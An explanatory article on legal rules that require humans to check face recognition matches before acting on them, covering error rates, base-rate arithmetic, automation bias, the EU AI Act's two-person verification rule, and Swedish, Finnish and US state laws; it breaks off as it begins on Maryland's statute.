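# Legal requirements for human review of biometric identification matches

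## What a biometric match is, and the three kinds of rule attached to it

Biometric identification uses software to work out who somebody is by comparing a physical or behavioural feature, most often the face, with stored records of known people. Police forces use it to put names to faces in camera footage, and some shops use it to spot people they have banned. A match is the software's report that two samples, usually face images, may come from the same person. Police have arrested people because of wrong matches. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a spring 2026 policy report from the Federation of American Scientists, counts at least nine documented cases of this in the United States. Legislators, courts and police forces have responded with rules that require people to check a match, or to find other evidence, before anyone acts on it.

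### How a search works

The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) divides the process most systems follow into three operations. The software first detects whether an image contains a face. It then extracts facial features and turns them into a mathematical representation called a template. Finally, it compares that template with another and produces a similarity score, a number for how alike the two faces are. Developers train the software on very large sets of photographs, adjusting it to raise the score for two images of the same person and lower it for images of two different people. The score need not correspond to the probability that the match is right.

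Such a comparison has two uses. In verification, or one-to-one matching, a person claims an identity, for instance by presenting a passport, and the software compares their face with a single stored image. In identification, or one-to-many matching, the operator has an image of an unknown person (the "probe") and searches a database for a face that resembles it. The database, called a "gallery" in the technical literature, holds templates made from photographs, along with names or other details, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US body that tests this software. A database may contain millions of mugshots or driving-licence photographs. A watchlist is a narrower database of people the operator is looking for.

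Rules on human review mostly concern identification. Recital 17 of the EU AI Act describes remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. It excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity, on the grounds that they are likely to have a minor impact on fundamental rights.

The software reports a match when the score exceeds a set threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer matches between different people (false matches) but more missed matches. When the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with a set of mugshots, the software wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that the testers had used the default threshold of 80%, whereas its documentation recommended 99% for police work. That objection was fair,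 but a police force could also have left the default in place.

An operator can also search without a threshold, a mode that NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) calls "investigation". The system returns a candidate list, which ranks the closest look-alikes in the database, however weak the resemblance. The list has a top candidate even when the person in the probe image is not in the database. An examiner then goes through the list by eye, which *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) points out is itself a much smaller one-to-many search. The examiner can pick the right person, pick the wrong one, or miss the right one.

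Searches also differ in when they happen. In a retrospective search, police take an image they already have, perhaps from a security camera or a victim's phone, and compare it with a database. In live use, the software compares every face that passes a camera with a watchlist, and a match appears as an alert while the person is still nearby. *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) reports that police in 16 EU member states use the retrospective kind; in Austria, 581 uses led to 83 identifications. The AI Act calls the two kinds "post" and "real-time", and Recital 17 says that minor delays should not be introduced to escape the rules on real-time use. The two kinds give the reviewer, the person who checks a match before anyone acts on it, different amounts of time. An examiner with a photograph from last month's burglary can come back to it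 later, while an officer with a live alert may have less than a minute to check it.

### How accurate the software is

NIST reports two error rates for identification. The false negative rate is the share of searches that miss a person who is in the database, and the false positive rate is the share of searches for someone who is not in it that return a match. Both are now very low on good photographs. In the early-2025 results that the Federation of American Scientists summarises, the best system searched 1.6 million mugshots for a match to a new mugshot. It missed the right person in about one in 2,000 searches, at a threshold that gave a false positive rate of about one in 300. For one-to-one comparison of two mugshots, the best system at the end of March 2026 missed one true pair in 500 with the threshold set to allow one false match in a million.

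These figures have probably improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August that its latest entry made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry in NIST's visa and border test, and that it ranked first in searches of 12 million mugshot identities. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between vendors are also narrowing. But a police force may not use the top-ranked software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* found that Britain's Police National Database was running a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the vendor had since updated several times.

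A single average false match rate also hides large differences between groups. On NIST's data, the top system of March 2025 falsely matched about one pair in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. The ratio between two such rates is noisy when the groups are small, and mislabelled visa photographs can inflate it. The chief scientist of one leading company told the federation that the difference between racial groups is a factor of about 1.5 in practice. Even so, applying one threshold to a mixed crowd may well produce false alerts at different rates for different groups.

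Faces in camera footage are much harder to match than mugshots. When the best mugshot system matches a kiosk photograph against a database of visa pictures, its miss rate rises about eighteenfold, to roughly one in 30, even though a kiosk is a fairly favourable setting. On a security camera, the face may be small, turned away, badly lit or half hidden by a hood. Each of these changes the template, so two images of the same person can score no higher than images of two strangers. The operator can lower the threshold to miss fewer people, but this lets in more false matches.

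Nobody has a good figure for how often this happens in police work, because there are no large collections of poor images in which researchers know who everyone is. Experiments with degraded images give some idea. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) tested a threshold tuned separately to each set of conditions, which no police force can do. Under severe degradation, the probes it accepted led to the right person only 66 to 84% of the time. A different method, which accepts a result when several matching programs agree on the top candidate, was right 97 to 100% of the time. Filtering out bad images in advance is not simple, because a poor score for image quality does not always predict a matching failure, according to Singal (2026) in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*. NIST had already concluded in 2019 that for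 at least 5% of images the scores could not separate true matches from false ones, and that a human would have to decide.

### Nineteen alerts

Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera in a day and that 10 of them are on the watchlist. The software finds 9 of the 10. Of the other 99,990 people, it falsely matches 1 in 10,000. The numbers are invented for the arithmetic:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
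- False alerts: 99,990 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 10
- Share of alerts that are wrong: 10 ÷ 19 ≈ 53%

So more than half of the alerts point at the wrong person, although the software made a mistake about only 11 people in 100,000. People who are not on the watchlist outnumber those who are by about ten thousand to one, so even a tiny error rate produces about as many false alerts as true ones. With 100 wanted people in the same crowd, there would be 90 true alerts and still about 10 false ones, so only a tenth of the alerts would be wrong. A vendor cannot promise any particular share of correct alerts, because that share depends on who walks by.

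The rate of 1 in 10,000 is per passer-by, but a vendor may quote a rate per comparison instead. The software compares each face with every entry on the watchlist. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is *f* and the list has *N* entries, the chance per passer-by is roughly *N* × *f*, as long as that product is small and the comparisons are roughly independent. A list of 1,000 entries therefore needs a rate of 1 in 10 million per comparison to reach 1 in 10,000 per passer-by. If the list grows to 10,000 entries and the force keeps the same threshold, the day's false alerts rise from about 10 to about 100.

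The reviewer sees 19 unlabelled pairs of photographs and has to separate the nine correct matches from the ten false ones. Confirming every match means that officers stop ten people who are not on the list, while rejecting every match has the same effect as switching the camera off. Review cannot find the tenth wanted person, who never triggered an alert. The false matches are also hard to spot, because they are the ten passers-by, out of nearly 100,000, whose faces the software found most like somebody on the list, and a human may well see the same resemblance. A retrospective search can produce an even higher share of false matches. If it returns a candidate list of 20 different people, at least 19 are wrong, and possibly all 20.

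### Three kinds of rule

A review rule legally requires one or more people to check a match before anyone acts on it. For example, a rule might require a control-room officer to compare the two photographs before sending colleagues to stop someone. The EU AI Act has a stricter form, two-person verification, in which at least two people must separately confirm the match.

A sole-basis rule bans decisions that rest on the match alone. Under Washington State's statute, for instance, police cannot use a match as the sole basis for probable cause, the degree of suspicion that US law requires for an arrest. Such a rule requires other evidence, but it does not necessarily require anyone to compare the faces carefully.

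An independent-evidence rule requires investigators to find evidence that does not derive from the match, such as a record that the suspect's bank card was used to pay at the scene. The Detroit police accepted a rule of this kind in a 2024 court settlement. Photo lineups, in which a witness tries to pick out the culprit from a set of pictures, are a harder case, because if police include the matched person's photograph, the witness is choosing from a set that already contains a look-alike picked by software. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, built lineups around the top-ranked wrong person from databases of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 images. Witnesses were more likely to choose wrongly, and more confident in the wrong choice, when the database was larger, because a larger database contains a closer look-alike.

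A police force can therefore satisfy one of these rules while breaking another:

| What police did before the arrest | Review rule | Sole-basis rule | Independent-evidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two officers compared the photographs and agreed; nobody looked for other evidence | Met | Broken | Broken |
| Nobody compared the photographs; a witness picked the matched person from a lineup | Broken | Met, at least on its wording | Broken |
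| Nobody compared the photographs; bank records placed the suspect at the scene | Broken | Met | Met |

The first row leaves some room for a police force to argue that its officers' agreement counts as something beyond the match. That reading seems weak, since the officers looked at the same two photographs as the software and learned nothing new about the crime, but a careful drafter would rule it out explicitly.

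Sole-basis rules are meant to stop police from acting on a match alone, a familiar failure in the United States. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, reports a complaint alleging that North Dakota police treated a match as probable cause with no corroborating evidence; the woman spent six months in jail. Many forces already tell their officers that a match is only a lead. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, cites a Washington Post investigation and says that officers routinely ignore this and arrest the most likely match without investigating first. Guariglia's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wants police use of face recognition banned.

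### Where the rules come from, and automation bias

The idea is older than usable face recognition. A French data protection statute of 1978 barred administrative and private decisions assessing a person's behaviour from being based solely on an automated profile. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive adopted the principle, which is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. That article gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A parallel directive covers the police.

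The word "solely" is a weak point, because an organisation can try to avoid the rule by having a person approve whatever the system produces. In their guidance on Article 22, European regulators say that human involvement must be more than token and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

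Human involvement can also become a token gesture unintentionally, through automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. A reviewer affected by it looks at the photographs mainly for similarities and confirms a false match because the software proposed it. Researchers studying aircraft cockpits popularized the term in the 1990s, and the AI Act now requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of this bias.

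Some reliance on the software is reasonable. According to the federation's report, it is often more accurate than people, and its errors fall on difficult cases that people may be unable to correct. But its overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a particular alert is correct. In the example, the software was right about 99,989 of 100,000 people but wrong about 10 of the 19 it flagged. A reviewer who has heard only the first figure has good reason to press "confirm".

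## Applying the EU rule that two people must confirm an identification

Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a remote biometric identification system (a "deployer") may not act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. A shop, for example, could not send a guard after a customer if only one employee had confirmed the match. The rule does not apply until December 2027, and EU or national law can exempt the police from it.

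### Which systems the rule covers

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, limits the rule to systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. That point covers remote biometric identification, which by definition identifies people without their active involvement.

Most borderline cases depend on whether people are actively involved. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), people must consciously present themselves to the sensor, so a notice about the camera is not enough. A passenger who walks up to a scanner to open a metro gate is actively involved, while one who passes under a surveillance camera on the station ceiling is not. How the system uses the image also matters. A border gate that checks a traveller's face only against their passport is outside the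 rule, but becomes a remote identification system if it also searches a criminal database.

Point 1(a) covers searches that start from private cameras, such as one in a burgled house, as well as cameras in public places. It can also cover systems that identify people by a voice recording, a way of walking or a fingerprint left at a crime scene, as well as by face. But when police photograph a suspect as part of normal custody procedure and search a database with the picture, the European Commission's draft regards the suspect as actively involved, so the two-person rule does not apply. That description fits a person under arrest poorly. Elsewhere the draft lists samples taken in custody "with coercion" among the inputs for searches that do count as remote identification, so the rule may still apply when police use force.

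A provider can also argue that its system is not high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task, unless the system profiles people. The provider makes this assessment itself but must document it and register the system, and a market surveillance authority can overrule the assessment.

This exemption could matter a great deal because police forces often describe a match as only a lead. A 2026 draft bill, the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle hallituksen esitykseksi eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta annetun lain muuttamiseksi*, treats a system for searching recorded material as not high-risk if its use is limited to preparatory tasks. On a generous reading, that would exempt most police searches from the two-person rule. However, the European Commission's draft includes comparing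 a crime-scene image with police databases to get a ranked list of candidates among its examples of remote identification. Under that draft, adding a human check is not enough to take a system out of the high-risk class. The Finnish reading therefore looks hard to defend for ordinary searches of a mugshot database.

### What the two people have to do

Article 14(5) bars any "action or decision" based on the identification until two people have confirmed it. This is wider than the Act's sole-basis rules, which concern only decisions with an adverse legal effect. Sending an officer to stop someone is an action. Read literally, the term also covers requesting the bank records of the person the software picked out. If that reading is right, the two reviewers have to finish checking the match before investigators start looking for other evidence about that person.

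The reviewers must be "natural persons", so a second matching program does not count. Both must confirm the match, so one rejection leaves the deployer a confirmation short. However, the article does not limit the number of attempts. If the second reviewer rejects a match, a manager could ask a third, and two confirmations out of three seem to satisfy the wording. A deployer can address this in its own procedure by treating any rejection as final, or by requiring a senior person to record why a rejection was not treated as final.

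The Act's recitals, which explain its articles but do not override them, make the rule easier to satisfy. *Recital 73*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from one organisation or several, and one of them may be the system's operator. The check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and automatically logging each person's verification could be enough. In a control room, the operator who receives an alert could compare the faces and press "confirm", and a colleague at the next desk could do the same, without either having to write down reasons.

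The Act does not define "separately", so it is unclear whether the colleague may see the operator's answer first. The word could mean only that each person must do their own check, so that two people may not look at one screen and agree, and a supervisor may not simply countersign. It could also mean that each person must reach an answer without knowing the other's. This stricter meaning better fits the purpose of the rule. Under Article 14(2), oversight is supposed to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights, and a reviewer who knows that a colleague has confirmed the match has one more reason to agree with it.

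The text favours the looser meaning. The legislators did not write "independently", they warned against delay, and they let the operator count as one of the two people, which suggests that they had a fairly light procedure in mind. A court would probably accept two individual checks even if the second reviewer knew the first result. However, the software can easily withhold the first result until both people have responded, and a deployer that does this complies on either reading. Both reviewers will still know that the software proposed the match, because the rule does not require anyone to hide that.

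The two reviewers must also have the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act sets no examination, number of training hours or minimum score. Competence presumably includes being able to compare unfamiliar faces, which is a different skill from operating the software. Authority presumably means being able to reject a match without asking a superior, since Article 14(4)(d) requires that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard or reverse its output. A trainee guard who needs the shift manager's permission to dismiss an alert would lack that authority. The Act's general duty on AI literacy does not supply a standard either, because since the 2026 amendment it has expressly required no specific level of literacy from anyone, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains.

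### Who owes which duty

Article 14(5) regulates the oversight measures described in Article 14(3), which the provider either builds into the system or identifies for the deployer to carry out. It does not directly require the deployer to appoint two reviewers. A provider might disable the button that dispatches a guard until two different users have logged in and confirmed the match, or it might describe a two-person procedure in the instructions for use. Article 26(1) then requires the deployer to follow those instructions, and Article 26(2) requires it to assign oversight to suitable people and give them the necessary support.

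| Duty | Article | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in or specify a check by two people | 14(3), 14(5) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias | 14(4)(b) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Make the system able to log who verified a match | 12(3) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Assign competent and trained people with authority and support | 26(2) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
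| Take no adverse legal decision solely on a live match | 5(3) | Law enforcement | 2 February 2025 |
| Take no adverse legal decision solely on a match in recorded material | 26(10) | Law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |

The law is less clear if the provider's instructions leave out the two-person check. The deployer could argue that it followed the instructions and that the provider is at fault. Recital 73 weakens that defence because it is worded as a limit on what the deployer may do, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. A cautious deployer would assume that the rule binds it directly and would ask for a two-person function in the purchase contract.

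Article 12(3) requires the system to be able to log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. It does not require the log to show what each person answered, how long they looked, or whether they could see a colleague's answer. An inspector may therefore be unable to tell from a log that meets Article 12(3) whether the checks were separate.

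Two confirmations are not enough for the police. Article 5(3) bars law enforcement from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of a live system, and Article 26(10) does the same for searches of recorded material. The European Commission's draft describes the second ban as additional to the human oversight required by Article 14. It gives checking whether the person was somewhere else as an example of the further analysis police might do. This supports the view that two officers' agreement does not count as further analysis, but it does not quite settle the matter because the draft does not exclude other kinds of analysis.

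These two sole-basis rules do not apply to private companies. Once two employees have confirmed a match, the AI Act does not require a shop to find any other evidence before asking a customer to leave. Data protection law may still stop the shop from using the system at all, because listing a use as high-risk does not make it lawful.

### The exemption for police and border authorities

The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law "considers" it disproportionate. Police cannot invoke this exemption without such a law. The Act contains no test of disproportionality, and it does not specify whether the law must expressly call the requirement disproportionate or whether a government decree would be enough.

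The exemption removes only the requirement that two people confirm a match. The sole-basis rules and the general oversight duties in Article 14 still apply, but none of them expressly requires anyone to compare the faces in every match. A legislature that waives the second reviewer but wants to keep the first should therefore write a rule requiring review by one person.

Sweden had a clear opportunity to use the exemption in 2026, when it legalised live facial recognition by the police. The Swedish parliament's summary, *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, lists the permitted purposes, which include finding certain victims of crime, preventing an imminent crime that endangers life, and locating people suspected or convicted of serious offences. Police need a permit from a prosecutor or a court, but in urgent cases they may start without one if they apply within 24 hours.

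Sweden's law on real-time facial recognition in law enforcement, *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), neither keeps nor waives the two-person check. None of its 18 sections mentions a second reviewer or requires anyone to check a match before officers act on it. Its safeguards apply before and after the search. The permit must name the person sought and state the purpose, the area, the period (at most a month) and the reasons. Police must normally notify a person they have identified or located in a criminal investigation.

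Nothing in the preparatory documents suggests that the government found a second check disproportionate either. *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, by the parliament's justice committee (Justitieutskottet), sets out the government's reasons for allowing the technology. The government stressed that software can do in seconds what normally takes days or weeks, and that quick action can be decisive in catching someone on the run. It could have used this need for speed to argue against a second check, but its discussion of proportionality concerns whether to use the system in a given case and how far it intrudes on people. The dissenting parties' objections were likewise about other matters, including permits, notification, privacy, the required degree of suspicion and a later evaluation of the law.

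The two-person rule should apply to the Swedish police, because the Swedish law does not say that the check is disproportionate. An EU regulation binds the police directly, without a national law to repeat it, and the exemption depends on a law that considers the check disproportionate. A lawyer for the police could answer that this finding may appear in another Swedish law or be implied by the emphasis on speed. The second argument seems weak, since an exception implied by a general wish to act fast would leave the rule with little effect. The question has no practical effect until Article 14(5) applies, about 17 months after the Swedish law took effect on 1 July 2026. Before then, the AI Act bars the police from relying solely on a live match but does not require two people to check it.

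Sweden's permit system reduces the number of false matches that reviewers will see. Each permit concerns one named person, so the watchlist for a search may have a single entry. With a false match rate of 1 in 10 million per comparison, 100,000 passers-by a day would produce about 0.01 false alerts, compared with about 10 for a watchlist of 1,000 people. Having fewer errors to catch somewhat weakens the case for a second reviewer, but it weakens the case for an exemption even more, because checking so few alerts twice takes hardly any time. There would be more false alerts if police searched under many permits at once or lowered the threshold to avoid missing the person.

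Finland's draft bill concerns recorded material. It would create a permit office inside the National Police Board, separate from operational police work, to approve searches for the movements of a known suspect or convict. The Finnish Government's explanatory memorandum discusses Article 26(10) at length, including its sole-basis rule, but does not mention Article 14(5). It describes the software's candidate matches as only indicative and adds that an official, a natural person, always takes the final decision. The AI Act requires two people, but the memorandum mentions the single official only in describing how the police work. Its section-by-section commentary on the bill contains no waiver, so the two-person rule would apply by default, as in Sweden.

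Finnish police expect to need about ten of these permits a year. It would be hard to argue that a second reviewer is disproportionate for so few cases, although the estimate excludes searches to identify an unknown suspect, which need no permit and are presumably more common. The same memorandum suggests that most governments have made little progress on their own legislation. It reports that several countries, including Austria, Ireland and Spain, have put off choosing an authority to grant the permits, and that Article 26(10) does not apply in Denmark because of its opt-out from parts of EU justice policy.

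### When the rule starts to apply

The two-person rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, to 2 December 2027. The main reason was that the technical standards were late. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

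Some systems will come under the rule later than December 2027 or never. Those already on the market by then fall under the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas explains that this exemption applies to the type and model, so a vendor that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones. A shop could therefore buy a camera system in 2029 and never have to follow Article 14(5). But providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever the system's age, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The sole-basis rule for live police use has no transition period and already applies.

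The rule's reach depends largely on what counts as a significant change. Face recognition vendors release new algorithms often, and a new algorithm can alter both the error rate and the kind of face the system gets wrong. If replacing the algorithm counts, most systems will probably come under the rule within a few years, but some owners would have a reason to keep older, less accurate software to avoid the new duties. If it does not count, a vendor could replace the part that produces the matches and still rely on the exemption for old designs.

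On 19 May 2026, the Commission released draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but none appears to have come out by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, and the general part of the text, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The guidelines will still carry weight in practice because the national authorities that supervise the Act will start from them, as *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), from the compliance company Secure Privacy, points out.

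These guidelines deal with classification, so they will not explain what "separately" means. The Commission is also preparing guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers, including human oversight, and those would be the natural place to explain it.

### A stadium gate, a shop camera and a police search

A football club might put a face recognition camera at its entrance to stop banned supporters. The European Commission's draft uses almost exactly this example and places it outside point 1(a), because supporters have to step in front of the system to get in. Article 14(5) would then not require a second person to confirm the identification before a steward turns a supporter away. If someone throws a flare during the game and the club searches footage from its wall and ceiling cameras to identify them, the system is remote and two people must confirm the result.

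The distinction is easy to apply, but it fits poorly with recital 73, which justifies the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. A supporter wrongly refused entry is worse off than one whom the club wrongly picks out from footage and clears the next morning. The answer may also depend on how the club installs the camera. Supporters who stop at a marked spot and face a sensor are taking part, but a camera that scans the whole queue from above the turnstiles works much more like the ceiling camera in the metro station. A club that used such a camera and relied on the stadium example would be taking a risk.

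A shop that compares everyone who walks in with a list of suspected thieves has a weaker argument for exclusion, because its customers come to buy something and do not present themselves to the camera, even if there is a sign at the door. The European Commission's draft does not discuss this exact case, but its treatment of surveillance cameras in metro stations and on private property suggests that point 1(a) covers it. The exemption does not apply because the shop is not acting for the police, so two people would have to confirm the match before a guard approached the customer.

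Many shops have only one guard on duty. Recital 73 allows the second reviewer to work for another organisation, so a remote monitoring centre could do the second check if it answers while the customer is still in the shop. If nobody answers, the guard may not act on the match. The guard could still respond to something the customer visibly does, such as hiding a bottle under a coat, because that response would not be based on the identification. Following the customer because of the alert is probably an action under Article 14(5), although the Act does not define a minimum threshold for an action.

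Suppose police take a still image from footage of a burglary and search their mugshot database to identify the burglar. The European Commission calls this an initial identification, which needs no permit when it rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the offence. Two people must still confirm the candidate before investigators act, unless a law has lifted that requirement. The police must also document the search in the case file, and they may not base an adverse legal decision on the match alone.

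If the police then search station cameras to find out where the named suspect went, their purpose changes from identifying a person to locating one. This is a targeted search, and the police must request authorisation no later than 48 hours after starting it, from either a judicial authority or an administrative one whose decision a court can review. The search can return dozens of sightings, but two people would not need to check them all, because Article 14(5) concerns the identification on which the deployer acts. If the police plan a roadblock based on the last sighting, two people must confirm that sighting. The rule may not cover the earlier step of grouping faces within footage from the crime scene. In the Commission's view, software that only does this, without comparing the faces with an outside database, is not remote identification.

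### Awareness of automation bias, and how anyone could test it

In all of these cases, the value of the check depends on whether the reviewers resist the software's suggestion. Article 14(4)(b) of the Act requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this duty is misplaced, because the bias arises partly from the system's design and partly from the setting in which people use it, and a provider has little control over the setting. They also question whether the Act should require awareness of the bias instead of regulating its risk directly.

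The objection is strong for face matching. A vendor can put a warning on the screen or show the similarity score less prominently, but it cannot decide how many alerts an operator handles in a shift, or whether a manager reprimands an operator for dismissing an alert that turned out to be correct. Overworked reviewers still lack time to look at the photographs, even if they have been told that they are likely to agree with the machine.

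The deployer does have some responsibility under Article 26(2) of the Act, which requires it to give the people assigned to oversight the "necessary support", a vague term that could include enough time. A provider could also write a maximum number of alerts per hour into its instructions, but it has little commercial reason to limit its customers this way. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on automation bias and make both providers and deployers accountable. Most of those standards are unfinished, so they could still include this.

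A supervisory authority would then have to find out whether the oversight works. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between two unsatisfactory methods. A checklist takes few resources but may fail to detect that oversight exists only on paper. Testing how well people oversee a system is more informative, but it takes a lot of resources and the results depend on the context. It is also unclear when a change in the system or the workplace should require a new test.

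An inspector using a checklist to assess compliance with Article 14(5) would look for two names in the log, two training certificates and a sentence about automation bias in the manual. A control room could pass even if the second reviewer pressed "confirm" within a second every time. An empirical test could mix known false matches into the ordinary alerts and count how many both reviewers confirm. Such a test needs many false matches. Even if the pair rejected 60 out of 60, their true rate of confirming false matches could be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. In a control room that receives ten false alerts a day, that rate would allow one wrongful stop every two days. The result would also hold only for similar images and a similar workload, so a test on clear photographs during a quiet morning would be weak evidence of how reviewers perform when the station is crowded at night.

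## Finding out what US state and federal rules require

The United States has no general federal statute like Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act. What police must do with a match depends mainly on the state, but within a state it can also depend on which agency runs the search, whose photographs it searches, and whether the statute is still in force. In some states, "human review" does not require anyone to compare two faces.

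### Washington's "meaningful human review"

Under Washington's 2020 law on government use of face recognition, a state or local agency that uses the technology "to make decisions" with legal or similarly significant effects on people must ensure that those decisions are subject to meaningful human review (Revised Code of Washington, *Meaningful human review*, 2020). The rule covers decisions to provide or deny loans, housing, insurance, education, jobs, health care, basic necessities and "criminal justice", and decisions that affect civil rights. The meaning of providing or denying criminal justice is uncertain, but an arrest clearly affects civil rights.

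Washington State's law defines meaningful human review as review or oversight by one or more people who have the required training and the authority to change the decision. One person is therefore enough, as *The good, the bad, and the regulated*, a slide presentation by the state's privacy staff, explains. The training must cover what the software can and cannot do, how to interpret and act on its output, and the review requirement itself. The required topics do not include practice in comparing unfamiliar faces.

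This person reviews the decision rather than the match. A sergeant could review a decision to arrest someone by reading the file and approving it, without opening the two photographs. The word "oversight" is looser still, since a manager can oversee a process without looking at each case. The law also sets no deadline for the review. An agency must arrange for review before it starts using the software for such decisions, but the wording does not clearly prohibit it from acting first and reviewing afterwards. A late review may do little harm when a loan is refused, but a person who has been arrested will already be in a cell.

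A police force could also argue that the review rule does not apply to it. Before using the technology, an agency must publish an accountability report stating whether the software will make decisions or only support them, but the review rule mentions only making them. A force that treats every match as a lead could report that its software only supports decisions and conclude that no review is required. A court might well reject this argument, because hardly any agency lets software decide outright and the rule would then cover almost nothing. Still, a drafter who copies Washington's wording should write "make or support".

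The law's only accuracy figure applies to the software. The accountability report must explain how the agency will deal with error rates that independent testing puts above 1%. That threshold is generous for searches of a crowd. In the earlier example of 100,000 passers-by, a false match rate of 1% per person would produce about 1,000 false alerts a day. The law sets no accuracy figure for the reviewer, so a reviewer could confirm every false match and still meet the requirement for meaningful human review.

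### The dispute over Washington's law

Joe Nguyen, a state senator who also worked for Microsoft, wrote the law, and the company lobbied strongly for it, according to Quartz's *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US*. Quartz also pointed out that the law did not regulate private companies' use of facial recognition.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed the law as a breakthrough that would let public agencies use the technology for good purposes, such as finding missing people, while protecting civil liberties. The law includes several protections besides the review rule. Police need a warrant for ongoing surveillance or live identification, except in emergencies and some missing-person cases. They may not use a match as the sole basis for probable cause, and must tell criminal defendants that they used the technology. Agencies must hold at least three public consultation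 meetings before finishing the accountability report. Vendors must let outsiders test their software and, if the tests find material unfairness between groups, plan a remedy within 90 days.

The state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted a moratorium instead. It objected that agencies could still use face recognition to deny people basic services as long as a human reviewed the decision, and that weak rules would help legitimise the technology's spread.

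The ACLU was right about the review rule. A single trained official with the power to say no satisfies the definition, however badly that official compares faces. The ACLU's objection has less force against the law as a whole, because the warrant and sole-basis rules do not depend on the reviewer's skill. The law permits much more than a moratorium would, but it adds real restrictions compared with having no specific statute, which was the situation in which many American police forces were already searching faces. Microsoft's interest in the outcome is a reason to read the wording closely, but it does not settle whether the rules are good. In June 2020, about ten weeks after the governor signed the law, the company said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until there was a national law.

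### Colorado's version

Colorado adopted nearly the same rule in 2022. Section 24-18-303 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, *Use of facial recognition service*, repeats Washington's operative sentence almost word for word, including "to make decisions", so the argument about software that only supports decisions can be made there too. As in Washington, the statutes' *Definitions* section defines meaningful human review as "review or oversight" by one or more trained people with authority to alter a decision.

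The differences are in scope. Colorado's definition of an agency expressly includes state institutions of higher education, so a public university that used face recognition to decide who may enrol would need a reviewer. Colorado's law also excludes generally available consumer products that analyse faces to help users manage their own address books or photographs for personal or household use. This exclusion covers an officer who sorts family pictures on a phone, but it should not cover one who uses the same feature to identify a suspect, because that purpose is not personal.

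The Colorado Revised Statutes (2022) require training for everyone who operates the software or processes personal data obtained from it. The training must be "periodic", with no set interval, and covers the same three subjects as in Washington. The Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Facial Recognition*, the official summary of the 2022 act, adds that an agency must test the software in operational conditions before using it for decisions with significant effects. The law does not require the agency to test its reviewers. As in Washington, police may not treat a match as the sole basis for probable cause.

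### Maryland's three requirements

Maryland's 2024 statute is much more specific about criminal investigations. The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2024) requires police forces to satisfy a review rule, a sole-basis rule and an independent-evidence rule.

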